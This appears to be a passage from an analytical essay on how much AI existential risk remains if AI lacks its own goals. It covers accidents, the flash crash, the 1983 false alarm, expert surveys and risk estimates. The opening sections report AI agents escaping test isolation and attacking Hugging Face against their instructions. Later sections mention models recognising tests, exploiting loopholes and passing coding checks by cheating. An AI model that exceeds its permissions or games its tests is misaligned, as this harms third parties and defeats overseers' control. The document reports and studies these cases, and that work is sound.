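The break-in is not clearly misuse under any of these schemes, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted it. Calling the testing unethical use would stretch misuse to cover ordinary negligence, as it would for the Uber crash.

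Whether an event is classed as an accident or as misalignment matters most to anyone asking what risk remains when AI has no goals of its own. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme, the break-in is an accident, like the case of the car that misread the road. Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, it is misalignment, in the same category as deceptive alignment, because the agents knew they were acting against their developer's wishes. Given the same facts, someone who sets misalignment aside would keep the break-in among the remaining risks under the first scheme and drop it under the second.

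It is also hard to say whether the agents had independent goals. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may just be pursuing its assigned goal by unauthorized methods. That fits most of what METR found, since OpenAI had asked the agents to pass the test. It fits less well with the agents that gave up their chance of passing to help the others, although a researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The agents ignored the limits in their instructions, which an agent with only delegated goals would have respected. But METR does not describe anyone ordering them to stop during the attack, so we don't know whether they would have resisted correction.

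Ngo's category works well from Hugging Face's point of view, because the company had to shut the intruders out whether a criminal, a government or nobody was directing them. A court, however, mainly has to decide who was responsible.

On the legal scale, OpenAI's instructions and its attempt to isolate the agents count against intent, and the earlier warnings count against a pure accident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign that one has understood is reckless, while missing it may be only negligent. The classification also depends a lot on how specifically we describe the event. OpenAI had good reason to expect that some agents would stray from their targets, but much less reason to expect that hundreds would organise an attack on another company.

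The level of fault could decide whether anyone broke the criminal law. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, notes that the main American law against hacking already has a recklessness standard. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, which may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a harmful system. Lotz reports that a recent California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

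OpenAI's public reply was closer to a structural argument. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Some evidence supports this. Ballard Spahr notes that Anthropic's models had broken into three companies' systems after a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Better conduct by OpenAI could have prevented this break-in but would have done little to prevent the next one at another lab.

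So the case gives some support to both Krueger and Shah. Talk of a rogue AI can excuse its developer, and so can talk of a problem the whole industry shares. But a structural cause doesn't rule out fault, because several companies can be reckless under the same pressure. Holding one company liable can also change the incentives for all of them. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the group behind the September lawsuit, told Lotz he hoped for this effect.

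Whether California's lawsuit could have that effect depends partly on how much it would cost OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, and about $42.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions that Ballard Spahr attributes to the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Bonta's other demands, that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, could cost it far more.

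## How bad accidents could be in systems without goals of their own

An AI with no goals of its own can still fail, but it has no reason to hide the fault or resist repair. Its operators can switch it off if they notice the problem in time. But switching it off won't end the harm if the AI has already helped to release a virus or start a war. The danger from such failures therefore depends on how often people would act too late and whether they could undo the damage.

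### Why mistakes seldom become disasters

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind left mistakes out of their safety plan because they find it fairly implausible that a mistake by itself could cause severe harm. They expect mistakes to become more harmful as AI takes more actions in the world. For example, a medical system that reads only digital records might miss something that doctors had told each other aloud. But they think society already prepares for worse, including deliberate sabotage. An organisation that defends itself against saboteurs has to withstand people who are looking for the most damaging thing to do, so it should also withstand a mistake. Where nobody expects sabotage, ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.

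Shah and colleagues want developers to apply the same methods to AI. A separate system, which they call a shield, can check each action before the AI carries it out, as one did for an AI that controlled data centre cooling. Developers can also deploy AI in stages, starting where little is at stake and fixing problems as they appear. Governments can ban AI from the few settings where a handful of wrong actions could do enormous damage. The leaders of the United States and China have already affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

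An organisation gives its own AI permissions that an attacker would have to steal, so the comparison with saboteurs is weaker than it looks. A power company's defences might keep out every hacker and still fail to stop its own control system from overloading a line. Reliable testing before release has also become harder, according to Bengio and colleagues, because models more often recognise a test or exploit a loophole in it. Staged deployment puts people at risk while developers are still finding the faults, as the Uber crash showed.

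Shah and colleagues name two settings in which a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm: the military, where competition may push armies to use AI despite the risk, and research, where an AI might invent something without realising how dangerous it was. Their research example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have warned that immune systems might not recognise such organisms. Without that warning, an AI doing research might have developed them in good faith.

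### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less confident in safety engineering. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to stop and think.

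A university is complex, but a problem in one department rarely spreads to others before someone can fix it. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built. He also thought extra safety devices could make matters worse, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

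The American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when computers did much of the trading, is a good example of how bad accidents can be in systems without goals of their own. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss, closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The fall briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value (CNN Money, 2010). MarketWatch also summarized the investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agencies that regulate these markets.

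Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other investments. E-Minis follow the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the company, done partly by hand and with attention to price, had taken more than five hours.

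The program used heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell extremely quickly, had begun passing the same contracts back and forth. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. In one period of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

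At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price steadied and then began to rise. The company's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices recovered.

Meanwhile, many firms' trading systems paused at about the same time, because the firms had programmed them to stop if prices moved too far. Each pause made sense for the firm involved, but together they left some individual shares with almost no buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed.

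Much of this fits Perrow's argument. One pause ended the crisis in one market, but others deepened the crisis in another. The circuit breakers meant to halt the whole stock market never triggered. Operators also couldn't have understood the crash as it happened, since investigators needed almost five months to explain it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates their full findings to 30 September.

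People still disagreed about the cause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and had an interest in defending its market, answered that the fund company's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in E-Minis, and that CME's own safeguards had worked as designed. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded the same way on the three previous days. That is compatible with Perrow's view that components can behave normally and still produce a disaster together. There may also have been some misuse. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

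The crash also partly supports Shah and colleagues. People could not have stepped in during those 15 seconds, but a safeguard they had built beforehand could. In response to the crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for any share that moved by 10% within five minutes. All of this was possible because a stock exchange can stop, cancel its worst trades and reopen the next morning.

### The false alarm of 1983

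A false alarm could lead to a nuclear strike, which nobody can cancel. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that an American missile was on its way, and then four more (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a way that maximised the reflection. This may have been the first such alignment since the system started operating the year before, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault.

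The alert went automatically to the headquarters of the general staff. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had less than five minutes to judge it, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). He decided it was false because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, didn't fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar. The system's designers had been proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals.

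Petrov's part in preventing a war is less certain than the popular story suggests. At least three higher levels of command would have examined the alarm, and Soviet forces may well have waited to fire until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If so, both Petrov's judgment and slack in the system protected the world, and Perrow would have recommended that kind of slack. A military AI that shortened the process to a few seconds would remove the slack, even if the AI was more accurate than the satellites.

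Petrov was useful mainly because he could use information that the satellites' software didn't. A modern AI might also know that a first strike with five missiles makes little sense. But it would not be much of a check if it relied on the same faulty sensors or had learned the same wrong assumptions as the warning system. A person who approved whatever the screen displayed would not be much of a check either.

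The United States had a similar scare in 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a warning computer by mistake. The National Security Archive quotes an account in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, sat alone in the night and did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour.

Surviving a few such false alarms is weak evidence that the checks work or that the risk was low. If each serious false alarm had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, the world would still get through ten of them about 60% of the time.

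### Do AI systems fail consistently?

Engineers can plan for accidents better if they know what kind of errors AI makes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI fails by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They reasoned that a system's errors should be the same on each attempt if it has a wrong goal and vary between attempts if it is a hot mess.

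Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The total error is the variance plus the square of the bias. They call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors come entirely from scatter.

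They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

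Larger models were not reliably more coherent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more coherent. Their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

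Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI to sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, the failures to prepare for are more like the flash crash than the paperclip maker.

The measure has some serious weaknesses, though. It is a ratio, so it can be higher for a model with less bias and less variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. The larger model has a quarter of the small one's total error, but its incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small one. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have less error and more incoherence.

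Inconsistent behaviour also doesn't show that a system lacks a goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night is unpredictable but still wants to get in. A consistent error doesn't show that a system has a goal either, since a model can get a physics question wrong in the same way every time without having one. The researchers scored programming by which automatic tests the code passed, so a model that passed them all by cheating would have counted as making no error.

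The researchers deliberately chose tasks with clear right answers, on which they believed the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers trained very capable AI towards a badly specified target. Such training is one of the main ways defenders of the original misalignment argument expect AI to acquire bad goals, so the experiments do little to weaken their case.

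It isn't clear that long reasoning causes incoherence either. When models had a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Models may instead reason for longer when they are already confused. The models tested also date from 2025, and newer agents can work for much longer. In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face and kept up an unauthorised attack, which looks much more organised than the incoherent behaviour the paper describes.

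### When a failure could be existential

Even an enormous accident might not be existential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic rather than existential when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery. It treats accidents mainly as something that makes other risks more likely and more severe. It also cites an argument that an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely improbable.

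The damage therefore has to be irreversible for the world as a whole. An AI that destroyed one country's power grid might do damage that the country could never fully repair, while the rest of humanity carried on. A failure is more likely to grow large enough to affect the whole world if the system operates on a huge scale, if it acts faster than people can respond, or if many systems share the same fault.

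Shared faults matter because average failure rates don't show them. Suppose AI runs 1,000 power stations, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, ten will fail per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there is practically no chance that even 50 will fail on the same day. If all the stations use one model and the failures come from a single fault in it, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will fail together.

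The distinction between bias and variance reveals little about goals, but it is useful for judging how bad accidents could be. Copies of a model share its consistent errors (bias), while their random errors (variance) tend to occur at different times. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging ten answers cut the variance to about a tenth but did not reduce the bias. Using models from several companies might help with the bias, but the same paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Averaging doesn't help once an AI has taken an irreversible action based on a bad answer.

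Researchers and regulators could look for each condition before a disaster happened.

| Condition | Evidence that it is present | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Power, food and water supplies in many countries fail in drills when operators switch the AI off | People or simpler machines keep essential services running |
| Speed | Records of near misses show harm spreading before operators or automatic safeguards respond | Safeguards halt the process in realistic tests |
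| Shared faults | Different models make the same dangerous error on the same inputs | Independent systems catch one another's errors |
| Irreversibility | AI can release something that spreads or launch weapons without a separate check | Each such action needs approval from someone with other sources of information |

The flash crash was fast and large, but its damage was mostly reversible. The false alarm of 1983 could have led to a nuclear war, which would have done irreversible damage, but people had a few minutes and several chances to catch it. An automated military system that acted as fast as the flash crash, with stakes as high as those in 1983, would be far more dangerous than either. Even a nuclear war started this way would probably leave survivors.

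A self-spreading organism may be the most plausible way for an AI without goals of its own to cause extinction by mistake. After a single error by the AI, the organism would spread on its own, and switching off the AI wouldn't stop it. This could happen even if the AI worked slowly and no other system shared its fault. The AI could spend months designing the organism, explain its work honestly and wait for permission at every stage, and the scientists supervising it might still approve the final experiment because they had missed the danger too.

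## Whether the remaining risks support the original conclusion

AI without goals of its own could still do enormous harm. Whether that harm supports a conclusion as strong as the original depends on what the original was, and people who argue about AI often treat three different claims as one.

### Concern, likelihood and cause

The original misalignment argument supported three claims. The first is that AI deserves great concern, so people should spend a lot of money and effort on making it go well. The second is that an existential catastrophe from AI is likely, and the third is that misaligned AI will cause it. People who accepted the argument had little reason to distinguish between them.

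Without the goal premise, the claim about cause fails, but the claim about concern is still well supported. Suppose the remaining risks added up to a 2.5% chance of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 200 million lives. Harms well short of extinction matter too, such as a coup in one country or a pandemic that kills tens of millions. But nuclear weapons and natural pandemics also deserve great concern, and anyone choosing between these problems needs to know how large each risk is.

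The dispute is therefore about likelihood, and defenders of the original argument never agreed on a figure. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of catastrophe, while Carlsmith's estimate rose from about 5% to more than 10%. Misuse and structural risk might come close to supporting Carlsmith's figures, but it is very hard to see how they could support near-certainty.

Mixing up the claims can mislead both sides. A critic who shows that AI won't have its own goals may conclude that there is little to worry about, while a defender may think that showing AI could help a dictator supports an old estimate of the chance of extinction.

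### Does a broader field answer the objection?

Some people would deny that moving from misalignment to other harms changes the subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety properly covers every attempt to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. They call this the Safety Conception and contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field deals mainly or only with catastrophes from future systems. They cite Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* as an example of the Catastrophic Conception.

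They find that many researchers endorse the broad definition but act on the narrow one. So they ask which definition would be best, rather than how people use the term. A good definition should explain why such varied research belongs to one field, and it should help reduce harm.

They think the broad definition does better on both counts. Much technical work, such as making models behave reliably on hostile inputs, applies to both small and large harms. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: it learned from text containing both. The narrow definition also automatically sidelines research on present harms, keeps experts on those harms out of political discussions, and makes it easier for companies to talk about safety while resisting regulation.

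If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, a researcher who moves from misalignment to misuse is still working on AI safety. That is a good answer to the complaint that the field has lost its subject, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely an existential catastrophe is. Researchers may do more good by changing topics, but the change isn't evidence of a higher or lower risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that they are arguing about terminology. The boundaries of a field affect what researchers read, who works together and which experts politicians consult, so better boundaries could reduce harm. This is plausible, and better boundaries might even lower the risk of catastrophe over some years. But the choice of boundary is not evidence about how large the risk is now.

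They also consider the worry that work on catastrophes would lose its priority. Under their definition, such work would have to earn priority over other work on its merits, and they suspect it would not. That is a judgment about the risks, which no definition can settle. The comparison might also be unfair, because researchers can measure bias in existing systems but not a takeover that hasn't happened.

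### What the estimate should be without misalignment

To illustrate how far an estimate should move when someone gives up the goal premise, suppose a researcher thinks misaligned AI has an 8% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, misuse a 1% chance and structural causes a 1.5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.985, or about 89.7%, so the total risk is about 10.3%.

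The researcher then decides that AI will not have goals of its own. The chance of avoiding both misuse and structural catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.985, which leaves a total risk of about 2.5%. Adding half a percentage point for accidents in obedient systems would make little difference. If the researcher still says 10%, they are claiming that the remaining risks are about four times as large as they used to think, so they need new reasons for the increase. Pointing out that misuse and structural risks are real does not justify it, because the old estimate already included them.

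Some increase is legitimate, because of the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe between misalignment and misuse. Suppose catastrophic misuse requires an obedient system, and the researcher used to give obedience a 50% chance. Their 1% estimate for misuse then came from multiplying that 50% by a 2% risk of misuse if AI is obedient. Once the researcher is certain that AI will be obedient, the misuse estimate doubles to 2%, and the total becomes about 3.5%.

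The less likely the researcher used to think obedience was, the larger this correction becomes.

| Earlier chance of obedience | Misuse risk once obedience is certain | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 4% | 5.4% |
| 12% | 8.3% | 9.7% |

Someone who was very pessimistic about alignment could change their mind about it and still reasonably put the risk of catastrophe at nearly 10%, but only if they already believed that obedient AI would lead to catastrophic misuse about one time in twelve. If they had never thought about that figure, they would have to argue for it now.

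Structural risk could instead fall. If half of the 1.5% came from races in which companies release misaligned AI too early, that half should disappear along with misalignment. For the researcher who used to give obedience a 50% chance, the total would fall from 3.5% to about 2.7%.

Real risks are not independent, so nobody should treat sums like these as forecasts. AI Impacts warns that the arguments on its list often describe the same scenario or rely on the same evidence. Someone who gave each argument its own probability and combined them as separate dangers would count part of the risk more than once, and could overestimate the total.

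### How experts divide the risk

The best historical evidence on how specialists divide existential risk comes from an August 2020 survey of researchers in AI safety and governance. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the views of 75 of the 135 researchers contacted. Assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, the researchers estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the one that had occurred.

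Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single hostile superintelligence and the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The others were a war that AI made worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%.

The researchers' estimates varied widely around these medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. The researchers were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine per cent said they had lowered their estimate for the hostile superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt the argument or, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett point out, may just have come to expect some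 other catastrophe to happen first.

The survey concerns existential outcomes, but it measures only how the risk divides, not how large it is. A researcher who put the total risk at 1% and another who put it at 50% could have given the same answers. If someone who put the total at 10% attributed half of it to misalignment, giving up the goal premise would leave about 5%, before any correction for misuse. That is a much smaller drop than in the invented example, where misalignment made up about three quarters of the risk.

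Even the 50% is only a rough guide to how much depends on the goal premise. The first part of Christiano's story works in a weaker form with obedient AI, and some of the "other scenarios" may have involved misaligned AI. The question also covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this would include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI could have prevented if someone had built it in time. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions.

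In a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

The study covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability for the highest level, "catastrophic".

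| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power were at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI with its own goals. This seems at first to strongly support people who have moved away from the original argument.

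But the study does not measure existential outcomes separately. Its catastrophic level starts at a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), a loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. It also includes threats to humanity's existence, so the 17% for AI pursuing its own goals could mostly reflect extinction or mostly reflect very expensive failures. Saeri and colleagues admit that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and that a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

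The cited forecasting tournaments show how much the threshold could matter. With a threshold of 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because different people took part, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The study's categories don't match the goal premise either. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and failures. "AI pursuing its own goals" covers much more than goals that persist despite correction. One expert's example is a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's database while working through its own checklist, but that might stop as soon as its owner objected.

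We also can't add the risks' probabilities together to get a total. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and those 18 alone would add up to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

AI Impacts asked AI researchers directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and half said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the poll's framing. Like the median of 25% from the 2026 summit, the 5% figure covers all causes of risk together. A better survey would ask the same people for both the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and the chance if every AI system accepted correction. The difference would show how much of the estimated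 risk depends on the goal premise.

### Telling broadening from concession

Even without that survey, readers can check whether an author who has changed their case states the new premises, openly revises the old estimate, gives a new argument that the harm would be existential, and recommends different measures.

Stating the premises matters because a new argument can rest on claims that nobody has examined. Someone who switches from an argument about misalignment to one about misuse needs to explain who would seize power, how they would get far enough ahead to do so, and why nobody could ever remove them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks and effects. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise the speaker had not stated.

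The guests left about a third of their causal premises unstated, but only about a tenth of their factual ones. When optimists and pessimists disagreed about existential risk, about two thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, so the guests often left out the kind of premise that most needed a defence. The models could have misread people, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. Koçak and colleagues also found that the pessimists relied most often on misaligned superintelligence, so the original argument was still common in this group.

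When an author openly revises an estimate, as Garfinkel did with a tenfold cut, readers can see how much the author has given up. An author can also honestly raise an estimate, if they explain what changed.

Concluding that the remaining risks are existential also requires a new argument that the harm would be permanent. In the original argument, the harm was permanent because nobody could stop the AI. Without another reason to expect permanent harm, the argument supports great concern but nothing stronger.

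Recommendations are harder to interpret, because an author could reasonably keep measures, such as legal liability, that help against several risks. It would be more suspicious to keep a policy that only made sense against rogue AI, such as searching models for hidden goals.

An author can broaden the case for existential risk while conceding part of the old argument. For example, they might lower their estimate of the risk from misalignment, add a careful new argument about dictatorship, and end up with a smaller total risk.

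The philosopher Toby Ord is a good test case because he gave a figure. *Critical Review of The Precipice* reports that his 2020 book put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with about ten percentage points of that coming from unaligned AI. Nearly four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord openly acknowledged that the leading systems were no longer game-playing agents but language models, which are not inherently agents, so the scenario from Yudkowsky and Bostrom that he had focused on "doesn't directly apply". He added that people would probably be able to make powerful agents out of language models, and companies have since done so.

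Ord also distinguishes two ways a risk estimate can fall. With climate change, people reduced the danger by emitting less carbon than they otherwise would have. Scientists also found that the climate was less likely to respond extremely strongly to carbon than they had feared, so the danger had been smaller than they thought all along. Only the second kind of change shows that an earlier estimate was too high. The move to language models was the first kind, because it changed what people built. Someone who lowered their estimate because of it would not be admitting that the original argument was wrong about agents.

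Ord's recommendations changed with the technology. He suggested that developers might first build aligned AI that was not an agent and use it to make agents safer, or that governments might ban advanced agents and keep the benefits of other systems. He revised the misalignment argument but did not replace it with a new kind of catastrophe. He thought language models already had plenty of information about human values, and that the remaining challenge was to make them care about those values. He also warned that companies were racing, which makes the original danger worse.

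Ord is less clear about the estimate. He did not quantify the effect of the move to language models, and readers could not be sure which risks his original ten percentage points covered. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes passages in which he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future controlled by AI, and asks whether his figure for unaligned AI included them. If it did, dropping the goal premise should remove fewer than ten points, but nobody could calculate how many fewer.

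The 2022 article by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, covered existential risks from AI in general, though it focused mainly on misaligned AI that seeks power. *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi and 80,000 Hours, 2025) announces a replacement that narrows the case to power-seeking AI.

The replacement, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, states its premises clearly as numbered claims, beginning with the claim that people will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals. It addresses severity directly by arguing that such AI might seek power and could disempower humanity. Qureshi is also open about what has changed. The organisation now expects powerful AI sooner than it once did, and it thinks the evidence gives some support to fears about power-seeking, though it is "far from definitive". Its main concern has stayed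 the same, so it does not need to recommend entirely different measures.

80,000 Hours gives the problem its highest priority, a rating that expresses concern and doesn't require catastrophe to be more likely than not. The narrower article makes that rating easier to check. If AI turned out to have no goals of its own, the article would lose its first premise, and readers could see that the rating needed a new argument. With the broader article, the organisation could have kept the rating while changing the justification from misalignment to misuse, and few readers would have noticed.
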